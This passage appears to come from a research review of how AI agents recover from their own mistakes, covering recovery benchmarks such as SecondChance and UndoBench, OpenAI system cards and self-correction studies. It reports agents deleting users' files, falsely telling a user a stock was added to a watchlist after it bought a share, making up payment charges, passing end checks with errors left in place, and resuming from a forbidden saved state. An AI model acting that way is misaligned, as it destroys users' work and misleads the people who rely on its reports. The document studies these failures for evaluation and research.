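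Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, argue that the whole system, not just the model, should be responsible for recovery. The system would decide which saved state the agent may resume from and what it may do next, or stop it from continuing. In their example, an agent has an approved version of a document and a newer version that failed a required check. After a tool fails, the agent restores the newer version exactly, repairs it and finishes with a valid document. The policy had ruled out resuming from that version, but a score for the final document would not show the violation.

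They therefore judge the choice of starting point, the accuracy of the restoration and the final result separately. They also want tests to include both cases where the system must continue and cases where it must stop, since a system that always stopped would otherwise look perfect. They supplied the policies and checks for their experiments themselves. The experiments show that a good final result can hide a bad recovery decision, but not how often this happens.

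### Searching when some actions are final

Reversible actions can also help an agent succeed, because they let it try one route and return to try another. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that searches this way. Each page state is a point in a tree, and each action leads to a new point. At each point, a language model proposes and scores several actions, and the program keeps a short queue of those not yet tried. The agent tries safe actions first, such as scrolling or following a link, and puts off destructive ones, which change data on the server or in the browser's storage.

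The program identifies destructive actions in two stages:

1. Before an action, it flags most button clicks and any press of the Enter key, with exceptions for labels such as "search" and "back".
2. After the action, it looks at the requests the browser sent. Requests that only fetch data count as safe, and those that usually submit, change or delete data count as destructive.

Only about 37% of the actions flagged in the first stage turned out to be destructive in the second, so the first stage delays many harmless actions.

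To backtrack, the program opens a new tab and jumps to the nearest page it can reliably reload from its URL. It then repeats the few actions needed to reach the target state, comparing the page with a stored snapshot before each one. If the two don't match, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab unchanged. But both tabs use the same server, so repeating an action that changed an account could change the account again.

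After a destructive action, the program discards all earlier states and starts a new tree from the current one. This prevents it from returning to pages that no longer match the server's data, but the program treats all lasting changes alike. Enabling roaming on the wrong line would count as destructive even though one command reverses it. The agent could still propose that command, but the search would not return to the earlier state by itself.

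With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, *WebOperator* succeeded on 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks, and about 40% of its successes involved at least one backtrack. An ablation on 155 tasks shows which parts helped:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Several proposed actions, no tree search | 54.8% |
| With plain tree search | 51.6% |
| With handling of destructive actions and reloadable pages | 51.6% |
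| With rules for choosing the next action | 58.7% |
| With backtracking in a parallel tab | 60.0% |

Plain tree search, which only added the ability to backtrack, lowered the success rate. Most of the gain came with the rules for choosing the next action. These rules postpone destructive actions, but they also govern when to stop and when to repeat an action, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of preferring reversible actions. The parallel tab accounted for only two more tasks.

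### What OpenAI rewarded

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, describe training against destructive actions. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to run a command that permanently deletes work. OpenAI found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. During reinforcement learning, it therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

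A model can earn this reward by never reverting anything, including its own mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes training that addresses this problem by teaching the model to revert its own changes after long runs while leaving the simulated user's work intact. OpenAI reports that the model did much better at this task than earlier models, but about the same as GPT-5.3-Codex on the older test of avoiding destructive actions.

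OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports further improvement on both tests. But when OpenAI replayed parts of its own staff's coding sessions, GPT-5.5 was more likely than its predecessor to act as though existing work was its own. An agent that mistakes a user's edits for its own may delete them when it tries to undo its changes. Almost all of the misbehaviour OpenAI found in these replays was low-severity.

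These cards describe rewards for leaving other people's work alone and for cleaning up the model's own work. They also describe training the models to follow rules about when to ask for confirmation before high-risk actions on a computer. They don't mention a reward for choosing a reversible action when an irreversible one would also do the job.

The problem returned with GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) reports that the model's rate of destructive behaviour in OpenAI's own simulations was 0.019%, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's card attributed this behaviour partly to eagerness to finish the task and to assuming that anything not clearly prohibited was allowed. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that, after users reported deleted files, OpenAI's engineering lead announced changes to the model's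 instructions, more guidance towards safer permission settings and extra safeguards in the harness. These measures change the system around the model rather than its reward.

OpenAI reports that it also changed the training of the later GPT-6 Astra, including how it grades the model during reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Those flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't show how much of the improvement was in destructive actions.

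## Testing how an agent recovers from a given mistake

A benchmark that starts every task from a clean state is a poor test of recovery, because a careful agent makes few mistakes to repair, and agents that make different mistakes face repairs of different difficulty. Starting every agent just after the same mistake is fairer. Dokme and colleagues built *SecondChance* this way, and their procedure should work in any environment that a program can save and restore.

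### Starting from the mistake

1. Have several agents attempt ordinary tasks, and look for errors in the attempts that passed as well as those that failed.
2. Save the environment and the agent's history straight after an error. In the roaming example, that is just after the command for the home line returns its success message.
3. Before testing any agent, find out whether a fix exists. Either carry out a permitted sequence of actions that corrects the error, or show from the environment's code that no such sequence exists. If neither is possible, label the error "unknown".
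4. Restore a fresh copy for each run, and confirm that it matches the saved state before the agent acts.
5. Vary the help. Dokme and colleagues gave agents either no help, a notice that an earlier action was a mistake, the notice plus the action itself, or a repair plan. The plan described what the action had changed, how to undo it where a fix was known, and when to involve the user.
6. Score the parts of recovery separately: whether the error is corrected at the end, whether other data is intact, whether the agent was honest with the user, whether the task passes, and how many calls and tokens the agent used.

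To recover completely, as defined earlier, an agent in a customer-service task must tell the user about the error, meet the user's goal, follow company policy and make no false claims.

### What 12 models did with 129 errors

Ten open-weight models (models anyone can download) produced 4,568 attempts at tasks from τ²-bench, BFCL and AppWorld. A program flagged 1,886 changes that departed from the reference solutions, and a fixed procedure narrowed these to 129 errors. Those ten models and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, then resumed from the saved states. The OpenAI models were not tested on the 54 AppWorld errors, for a total of 5,760 runs.

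| Help | Corrected, all models | Complete recovery, all models | Corrected, GPT-6.1-sol | Complete recovery, GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice of an error | 2.3% | 1.9% | 21% | 15% |
| Notice and location | 2.3% | 1.7% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 10.5% | 5.0% | 43% | 27% |

GPT-6.1-sol did best by a wide margin, but it completed only 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% when given a plan. Telling most models that there was an error, or even which action was wrong, made almost no difference. On the τ²-bench errors, the other 11 models corrected nothing without a plan. GPT-6.1-sol did better there with each extra piece of information, correcting 24% unaided, 29% when told there was an error, 37% when told which action was wrong, and 42% when given a plan.

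A plan didn't guarantee a correction either. In a separate experiment on 18 fixable BFCL errors, the open-weight models corrected the error in 48 of 180 runs with an ordinary plan and in 74 when the plan also listed the exact commands.

Some agents corrected the error but didn't complete the task. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten τ²-bench errors but failed to meet the customer's request each time, so none counted as a completed recovery. Other agents told the user about the error but didn't correct it. On the τ²-bench errors with a known fix, gpt-oss-20b disclosed the error in 61% of its runs with a plan and corrected none.

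The benchmarks' own scores hid much of this. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 passing runs left the error in place. In a supporting study, GPT-5.5 resumed three times from each of 18 fixable τ²-bench errors. Without help, it passed the benchmark's test in 36 of 54 runs (67%) and corrected the error in none of them. A developer who looked only at task success would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Recovery rates also depend on the rule for honesty. Dokme and colleagues' main rule lets the agent disclose an error after fixing it. They also tried a stricter rule, under which the agent must explain the error and get the user's agreement before correcting it. In the same supporting study, when GPT-6.1-sol knew the location of the error, it completed 32 of 54 recoveries under the main rule but only two under the stricter one. When it had a plan that told it to ask first, it completed 44 under the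 main rule and 43 under the stricter one. A low score under a consent rule may therefore mean only that nobody told the agent about the rule.

### Errors without a fix, and fixes that do not last

Of the 129 errors, 57 had a demonstrated fix, 15 were impossible to fix, and it was unknown whether the other 57 could be fixed. With a plan, GPT-6.1-sol completed recovery from 27% of all 75 errors it faced, and from 54% of the 37 that had a demonstrated fix.

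The test results agreed fairly well with the labels. No run corrected an "impossible" error, and runs corrected only four of the "unknown" ones. But the models missed many fixes that existed, and 12 of the 57 fixable errors were never corrected by any model.

"Impossible" here means only that the agent could not undo the mistake without leaving a trace. In one BFCL task, the user asked the agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist tool at that point, so it placed an order to buy a share and told the user it had added the stock. The agent could cancel the order but not delete it, and the correction target, like the full database check described earlier, did not allow repairs that left a trace. Anyone adapting this method should therefore decide, before labelling the errors, whether a compensating repair such as cancelling the order counts as a correction.

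Dokme and colleagues also checked when repair became impossible in 30 of the BFCL attempts. In nine, the mistaken action itself ruled out a full repair, so only prevention would have helped. In 14, the agent could have fixed the error at any point up to the end of the attempt. The other seven were unclear.

Agents sometimes undid a correction later in the run. With a plan, this happened in 13 of the 84 BFCL runs that had corrected the error, 4 of 58 such runs in τ²-bench, and 1 of 26 in AppWorld. In another experiment, the test software repaired the error before handing over to the agent, and the agent undid the repair in 20 of 180 runs. A test that stops at the first correction would miss these reversals.

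Call counts also need careful interpretation, because an agent that gives up early makes few calls. On the fixable τ²-bench and BFCL errors, a typical run with a plan took between 7 and 12 agent calls, depending on the model. But dividing each model's total calls by its complete recoveries gives 21 calls per recovery for GPT-6.1-sol and 27 for Gemma-4-31B, compared with 391 for Qwen3-235B and 415 for Llama-3.3-70B.

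### Inheriting another model's mistake

The biggest limitation of *SecondChance* is that agents mostly have to recover from another model's error. All 129 errors came from the ten open-weight models, so GPT-6.1-sol never faced a mistake of its own. This could bias the results in either direction. An agent may spot another model's mistake more easily than one that follows from its own misreading of the task, but it may also struggle to reconstruct why the other model acted as it did, or assume that the earlier steps were sound. A thorough test would include both a shared set of errors, which is needed to compare agents fairly, and each agent's own errors, which are needed to predict how it will behave in use.

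The sample is also narrow in places. The 18 fixable τ²-bench errors come from 14 telephone tasks, and 17 of them involve acting on the wrong item, such as the wrong line. The main study ran each combination of model, error and help only once. A language model judged whether agents had been honest. Two of the researchers checked 60 of its answers and agreed with all of them, but those answers covered only ten conversations.

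### When the confirmation never arrives

An agent may also have to recover when it has done nothing wrong. Suppose it renews a subscription, the payment service charges the customer, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees only a timeout. If it tries again, it may charge the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this kind of fault.

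In such cases, an end check can pass the worse agent and fail the better one. If the grader looks for a final message confirming the renewal, an agent that retried and charged the customer twice passes, because its second attempt returned a confirmation. An agent that stopped after the timeout and asked someone to check the account fails, even though the customer paid only once. *UndoBench* detects the double charge by logging every change that reaches the service and counting duplicates. It still doesn't count a safe halt as a recovery if part of the task remains undone, but it records the halt separately from a duplicate charge.

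To separate recovery from general competence, Sah and colleagues ran every task in pairs with the same random seed, once normally and once with the fault. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the normal run in pair i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let Fᵢ be the same for the run with the fault. Then

**conditional recovery = Σ CᵢFᵢ ÷ Σ Cᵢ**

The conditional recovery rate is the share of successful normal runs for which the paired run with the fault also succeeded. Suppose two agents each succeed in 40 of 100 runs with the fault, all in pairs where the normal run succeeded. If the first agent succeeds in 80 normal runs and the second in 50, their conditional recovery rates are 50% and 80%. The second agent handles the fault better, although it is worse at the tasks without it.

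The main study ran 2,880 pairs on 12 tasks with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models succeeded in 83.54% of normal runs, and their conditional recovery rate was 46.72%. An agent that always recovered would have a conditional rate of 100%, so the gap between these two figures understates the effect of the fault. Across all pairs, success fell from 83.54% to 39.03%. When the agent's software simply repeated failed calls, 53.33% of runs with the fault produced a duplicate effect.

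Much of this result depends on the services rather than the models. With simple retries, conditional recovery was 0% on five tasks, where nothing stopped a repeated request from taking effect twice. It was 100% on three others, where the repeat was harmless or the service rejected it. A different mix of tasks would have given a different average.

Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better, with conditional recovery of about 21% under simple retries. Attaching an identifying key to each request, so that a service could recognize a repeat, raised this to only 33%, because only some services checked the keys. When Sah and colleagues made every service check them, recovery reached 97%. For this fault, changing the tools helped far more than using a stronger model.

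The timing of the fault also matters. In the main study, the change had always gone through, so an agent that never retried would have avoided every duplicate. In a further experiment, the connection failed before the change reached the service, so retrying was the right response. The two newer models recovered in 78% of these cases with simple retries. A test needs both kinds of fault, because one that uses only a single kind will favour either agents that always retry or agents that never do.

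### Recovery on a desktop and in tool plans

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu et al., 2026) and *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) apply the checkpoint method to agents that operate desktop software. Their benchmarks are GUI-RobustEval and OS-RecoveryEval (originally CUA-Recovery). *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park et al., 2026) instead pushes successful attempts off course and tests whether the agent can get back to where it was. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) gives models a plan of parallel tool calls that contains errors and scores how well they diagnose the errors and revise the plan.

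| Test | Source of the errors | Who has to recover | What the test scores | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bu and colleagues | Failed attempts by 12 agents | All agents, on the same 1,216 cases | Noticing the error; finishing the task | Best agent finished 46% of tasks one step after the error and 34% five steps after |
| Hu and colleagues | 619 failed attempts by six agents | Each agent, from its own errors | Noticing the error; finishing the task | Best agent recovered from 24% of states unaided |
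| Bang and colleagues | Deliberate detours from successful attempts | Each agent, from its own attempts | Restoring the earlier state | Asking agents to go back raised success by 18 points on average |
| Guan and colleagues | Mostly inserted errors of 14 types | All models, on the same 10,626 cases | Quality of the diagnosis and new plan | Average scores of 37 to 69 out of 100, with 89–95% of tasks passed |

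OS-RecoveryEval probably underestimates how often agents recover in ordinary use because of how Hu and colleagues chose the mistakes. They took only failed attempts and looked for the earliest decisive mistake that the agent had not undone. This excluded any mistake that the agent noticed and fixed, so every agent started from a point where it had already failed to recover once. Stronger agents also had fewer and harder failures. GPT 5.5 had only 27 failed attempts, compared with 167 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The recovery rates are still informative about the failures that remain.

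Hints helped more here than in *SecondChance*. The three strongest agents recovered from 18% of states unaided, 24% when told that an error existed, and 37% when also told the step, the application and the type of error. Dokme and colleagues gave only the location, which may explain some of the difference.

The hints mainly helped agents find where to correct the mistake. In one task, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment records, made up the charges, and copied them into a saved memo and a draft post. Correcting the post on screen would leave the memo wrong. When the mistake was in an earlier application, as here, unaided agents returned to that application in 33% of runs, and agents with the full hint did so in 93%. Yet agents recovered in only about one in ten of the runs where they returned, with or without hints.

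An agent can also notice an error and still fail to recover from it. Bu and colleagues tested GPT 5.1 alone and paired with Jedi, a smaller model that handles the clicking. Both noticed about 34% of errors, but five steps after the error, GPT 5.1 alone finished 11% of tasks and the pair finished 29%.

Recovery got harder with delay in both desktop benchmarks. Agents in OS-RecoveryEval could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, and none recovered unaided 25 steps after the error. Hu and colleagues attribute this largely to agents no longer being able to see the screenshot that showed the mistake. That is plausible, but the evidence for a sudden collapse is weak because recovery was already rare at 20 steps. Their percentages imply only five recoveries in 247 runs at 20 steps, compared with none in 180 runs at 25 steps.

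Bang and colleagues use the strictest test of whether an agent has restored an earlier state. They take an attempt that succeeds every time a program replays its actions, lead the agent off course partway through, and let it act. The program then replays the rest of the original actions. The state counts as restored if the task succeeds and the screen matches the earlier one. Replaying the actions can reveal hidden damage, such as an altered settings file, that comparing screenshots would miss.

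However, this test measures whether an agent returns to the earlier state, which is only one way to recover. An agent that repaired the mistake and carried on could fail the test, because the original actions might no longer fit the new state. This may partly explain why agents did so badly when simply left to continue. EvoCUA-32B, for example, restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time. Explicitly telling agents to go back helped, but adding a recovery step to ordinary tasks made no clear difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8% and EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, both within the variation between runs.

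*ParaRecover* reports high pass rates but low process scores. The process score is an average over 15 items, such as whether the model identified the root cause and whether it changed only what it needed to, so a score of 69 doesn't mean that a model recovered from 69% of errors. One item divides the fewest rounds needed by the rounds taken, which penalizes extra rounds even when the task succeeds.

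The rubric is more useful for locating weaknesses. The two models that Guan and colleagues examined in detail had the most trouble diagnosing redundant calls, which cause no visible failure. But a language model simulates the tools, and another scores most of the items. The scoring model gave the same score as humans about 81% of the time.

### Low recovery scores and their causes

These tests are a strong reason to score recovery separately from task success. They don't show which training reward, if any, made agents bad at recovering, because they compare finished models that differ in size, training data and rewards, and developers often don't publish the details. A model that leaves errors in place might have learned to do so from a penalty for each step or from a grader that didn't detect the damage. Other possible explanations are that its training included few examples of recovery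 or that it lacks the skill.

Bang and colleagues found that agents specialized for computer use gained less from instructions to go back than general models did. They suggest that training on attempts that only move forward weakens recovery. But the specialized agents also differed from the general models in other ways, such as the underlying models they were built on.

Hu and colleagues come closer to isolating a cause, because they varied the training of a single model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B:

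| Further training | Success from a clean start | Unaided recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Examples of clean success | 13.8% | 0.35% |
| Examples of recovery | 24.5% | 10.33% |

Clean examples made the model better at the tasks but didn't improve its recovery, though recovery at these rates amounts to only two of 571 runs. The 8,577 recovery examples improved both task performance and recovery, so some of the gain in recovery may come from greater general competence.

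The kind of error in the examples also seems to matter. Bu and colleagues trained a smaller model on 100,000 examples from human demonstrations, and it finished 10.4% of tasks after an error. Replacing a tenth of the examples with people's reflections on their own mistakes raised this to 11.5%, while replacing them with reflections on agents' mistakes raised it to 19.5%. But in another experiment, a model trained with 30% reflections did worse on ordinary tasks than one trained with none.

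All of this training was imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce examples and receives no reward. The results suggest that a lack of suitable examples can leave an agent bad at recovering from mistakes, but they are not evidence of how a per-step penalty or an outcome reward affects recovery. Testing that would require training copies of one model with different rewards, then starting each copy from the same saved mistakes.

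## Telling a missing ability from a missing incentive

An agent that leaves roaming on for the home line may not have noticed its mistake, may not know how to reverse it, or may have learned in training that reversing it isn't worthwhile. All three look the same in the record of the run. *SecondChance* gives agents different levels of hints to help separate the first two explanations. An agent that repairs the error once someone points it out could fix it but hadn't noticed it, while an agent that needs the exact commands couldn't work out the repair.

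Bang and colleagues test ability another way. After a computer-use agent fails a task, they return it to an earlier step and give it five tries. If at least one succeeds, the agent could do the task from there, so its failure to go back was the problem.

A missing incentive is harder to identify with hints. An agent trained to finish quickly may never check its work, so it will respond to a hint just like an agent that is bad at noticing errors. A hint also implies that someone wants the error fixed. And an agent may ignore advice because the advice is bad, not because it lacks the ability to use it. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents whose tools had failed in a copy of GitLab, a site for managing code. Compared with a neutral reminder, recovery advice changed success rates by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 percentage points in three comparisons, but the last two were inconclusive because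 some results were missing.

### The debate over self-correction

The question first arose about written reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, criticize the answer and answer again, with no outside information about whether the first answer was right. According to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the models often did worse the second time. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model rewarded for correct final answers had begun to re-examine its own reasoning. This suggested that models could correct themselves if training gave them an incentive to.

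One reply is that models already had this behaviour before reward training, which only made it more common. DeepSeek's own results support this, since the behaviour emerged directly from a base model, trained only to predict text. Backtracking can also appear without a reward for it. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied a model that reasons by repeatedly passing its internal state through the same layers, without writing anything. In 32% of cases on a four-choice test, the model settled on a preferred answer and later switched to another. About half of those switches ended on the right answer.

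If outcome rewards only amplify an existing behaviour, the earlier failures were partly due to a missing incentive. But rewards can also build ability. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained to judge whether an attempt succeeded and rewarded only for the final verdict. The models also became better at locating the first error, by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average in records of agent tasks. The gains were smaller than in mathematics, partly because an agent can fail by omitting an action, which leaves no wrong step to find. A model that corrects itself more after training may therefore have become better at noticing errors, more inclined to fix them, or both.

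### Errors that models can fix but leave alone

Silver and colleagues tested whether models recover from an error inserted into their reasoning. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then changed a detail in that opening, such as a decimal point or an arithmetic operator, and the original model continued as if it had written the altered text itself. In a second version, every model continued from the same altered openings, written by a different model. The table shows how often five of the models reached the right answer on grade-school problems.

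| Model | No inserted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

Without special training in long reasoning, Llama and Qwen recovered on about 40% or more of problems. The smallest model recovered on about 10%. QwQ is the most informative case because its recovery rate depended heavily on who had written the opening. Silver and colleagues found that it began checking itself only when the text was in its usual style. A developer who saw only the 24% rate would have underestimated its ability. The inserted errors may also be easier to spot than a model's own, since some contradict the problem statement.

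Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared noticing and fixing more directly, by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The measure is

**blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)**

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own reply rather than supplied by the user. For example, a drop from 60% to 21% is a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, on problems ranging from trivial sums to competition mathematics.

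Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With reasoning mode off, it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 4.5% to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% with reasoning on. The model clearly had the knowledge to fix most of these errors. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these figures don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

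Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples. In several common training sets for ordinary chat models, the median response contains none of the words that often mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two sets generated by reasoning models, the median responses contain 30 and 170 of these words. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two sets reduced its blind spot by 76%, although over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics. The fine-tuning used imitation without any reward, so it shows that missing examples can suppress correction even when incentives stay the same. Tsui also suggests that human raters favour polished answers, which would be an incentive, but the experiment doesn't test this.

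The blind spot is much less informative about errors that models make themselves. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The 64.5% figure therefore shows that models can leave errors they know how to fix, but it greatly overstates how many ordinary failures happen this way.

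### When the length limit hides the ability

A test can also make a model look unable to correct itself by cutting off its response. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", so the challenge gave no information about which answers were wrong. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on 1,000 questions.

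| Longest reply allowed | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 points |

Judged only on its short replies, the model in Lee's test would seem unable to correct itself, and pushback would seem useless or even harmful. But the same model fixed more than three times as many errors when it had room to reason.

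Lee also gives a rule for when a challenge helps. Let a be the accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k the share of right answers that it abandons. The change in accuracy is (1 − a)c − ak, so the challenge helps when

**a < c / (c + k)**

For the long replies above, the threshold is 0.432 ÷ 0.568 ≈ 76%, and the model started at 66%. OLMo-2 7B started at 76.6% on an easier test, where its threshold was about 74%. It corrected 36.8% of its errors, but its accuracy still fell by an estimated 1.2 points, although the confidence interval includes zero. So a drop in overall accuracy, like the one Huang and colleagues found, is weak evidence that a model can't correct errors. The model may be correcting many of them while also abandoning right answers, which are more numerous.

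Making a model less likely to abandon right answers can also make it less likely to correct wrong ones. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to stop it abandoning right answers, and read its final answers without letting it reason first. The rate at which it abandoned right answers fell from 6.1% to zero, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Training that penalizes a model for changing right answers might also reduce its corrections.

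### When the agent's history makes it repeat a failed call

Repeating a call that has just failed is an obvious sign that an agent revises poorly. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found a cause unrelated to the current task's reward: most agent software adds the failed call and its error message to the model's context. Gumaan measured how likely six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) were to write the same call before and after that text was added.

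In a simulated office with 12 tools, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average, relative to three alternatives that included the correct call. To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had recorded the call. This splits the change in the call's log-probability into two parts:

**total change = effect of the call's text + effect of the error message**

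For the smallest model, these were 21.69 and 2.23, for a total of 23.92. Averaged over the six models in the simulated office, the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect. The models tended to copy the text in front of them, and the error message did little to prevent this. In the other environment, program repair, the message slightly reduced the chance of a repeat, but copying had a much larger effect.

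Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 tasks with different ways of recording a failure.

| What happens after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| The call and error stay in the context | 42% | 31% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| A short description replaces the call | 33% | 16% |
| The software deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% |
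| The call stays, but the software blocks the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failure led to the most repetition. The model always chose its most likely next token, so given the same context as before, it usually made the same call. The instruction had no clear effect on repetition. It did raise task success, but the experiment doesn't show why.

These changes did not alter the model's weights or the task's reward, so a repeated call is poor evidence that training discouraged the agent from changing course. The last row also points to a lack of ability, because the agent solved no more tasks when it was blocked from repeating calls. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote ordinary prose when it should have called a tool.

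The effect weakened with size within each model family, and the experiments stop at 1.7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the much larger models that most developers use as agents. Earlier errors can also be associated with better recovery from later ones. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors within the same agent runs. Agents recovered unaided from 56.8% of the later errors, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type as the earlier one. They may have reused what worked the first time, or the types of error that recurred may be easier to fix.

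### An experiment that would isolate the incentive

To show that a reward discourages revision, a researcher would have to change the reward and hold everything else fixed. In the roaming example, this could be done with four versions of the reward, combining two graders with two step penalties. The table shows how much more an agent scores for undoing the error than for leaving it, if it is otherwise certain to finish the task.

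| Step cost | Grader checks both lines | Grader checks only the travel line |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 per action | +0.95 | −0.05 |

If agents respond to this incentive, those trained with the fuller check should undo the error more often. The step penalty should matter mainly with the narrower check, where it makes undoing the error score lower than leaving it, instead of the same. If the penalty reduces undoing equally under both checks, it has probably made agents act less in general. They could then also be looking up fewer records and so noticing fewer errors.

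The experiment would go as follows:

1. Start with copies of one model that already undoes some errors. If it never does, training has no such behaviour to reinforce, and the rewards could all appear to have no effect.
2. Train the copies on the same tasks, with the same tools, prompts, turn limits and number of attempts. Change only the reward, and repeat each version with several random seeds.
3. Have a model from outside the experiment attempt new tasks, and start every copy from its saved error states, as in *SecondChance*, with enough turns to make the repair.
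4. Grade every copy with the full check, including those trained with the narrower one.
5. Run the test again with a message that identifies the error and asks for a repair. If the copies do equally well when asked but differ when left alone, the reward changed how readily they look for errors or repair them. If they also differ when asked, it may have changed their ability.
6. Include some states without errors, to count needless undos.

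An experiment would need about 350 independent error states per version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between repair rates of 30% and 40%. Repeated runs from one state add less information than new states. Training seeds also matter, because two training runs with the same reward can produce different agents.

The incentive may still weaken a copy's skill at undoing errors, because agents learn from their own attempts and a copy that stops undoing errors gets less practice at it. A researcher could limit this by training every copy on the same fixed set of recorded attempts, scored under each rule, but that is less like the way developers train agents.

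### Studies that come close

The closest study is *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B using GRPO with a reward for the final result, then started the original and trained models from the same error states. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid, the error was a move away from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, where the agent can test and resubmit a program, the error was code that another model had damaged. They also collected failed tool calls from BFCL.

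| Test | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, task success after the error | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| DeepCoder-MT, task success after the error | 22.9% | 38.5% |
| BFCL, next action corrects the failed call | 27.2% | 41.4% |

After an error, the trained model's next action was better than the original model's in about two-thirds of cases. Over a general sample of states, it was better in fewer than half, so training did not improve its actions everywhere. This is good evidence that rewarding only the final result can improve recovery.

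However, the experiment compares training with no training, so it can't show whether the trained model gained ability, incentive or familiarity with the tasks. The errors are also milder than a change left on someone's account, because a wrong move only adds distance and a new program replaces the old one.

BudgetMix, a training method from the same researchers, comes closer to changing only the incentive. It keeps the reward the same and varies the turn limit during training from 10% to 100% of the usual number, so the agent often has too few turns to retry. On DeepCoder-MT with a quarter of the usual turns, the model solved 38.1% of problems at least once in eight attempts, against 29.2% after ordinary training and 34.0% before any training. With all the turns, it solved 61.2%, against 59.0% after ordinary training. The model seems to have learned from the varying limit to get more right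 early, without doing worse on longer runs. But these are success rates for whole tasks, so they don't show whether the model became more or less likely to repair a given error.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, gave a model practice at recovering from failed tool calls. Their method adds a message describing the fault, has the model try several ways to continue, and trains it on those attempts. Qwen3-8B's recovery rate on BFCL rose by 5.7 points. The method changes the situations the model trains on, so the gain can't be credited to a different reward.

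Their recovery rate also depends on which errors each model makes. Suppose an agent makes 60 easy errors and recovers from half, and makes 40 hard ones and recovers from a tenth. Its recovery rate is 34%. If training then teaches it to avoid half of the easy errors, the rate falls to 27%, even though it handles each kind of error as well as before. Starting every model from the same errors removes this problem. *ReTerm* (2026) restores saved failures, but uses them to collect a stronger model's repairs for imitation, so it too changes the examples and not the reward.

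The SCoRe test described earlier compared models trained with and without its correction bonus, but it scored each model on its own first answers to mathematics problems. TACA, also described earlier, changed the credit for tool calls but did not measure repairs separately.

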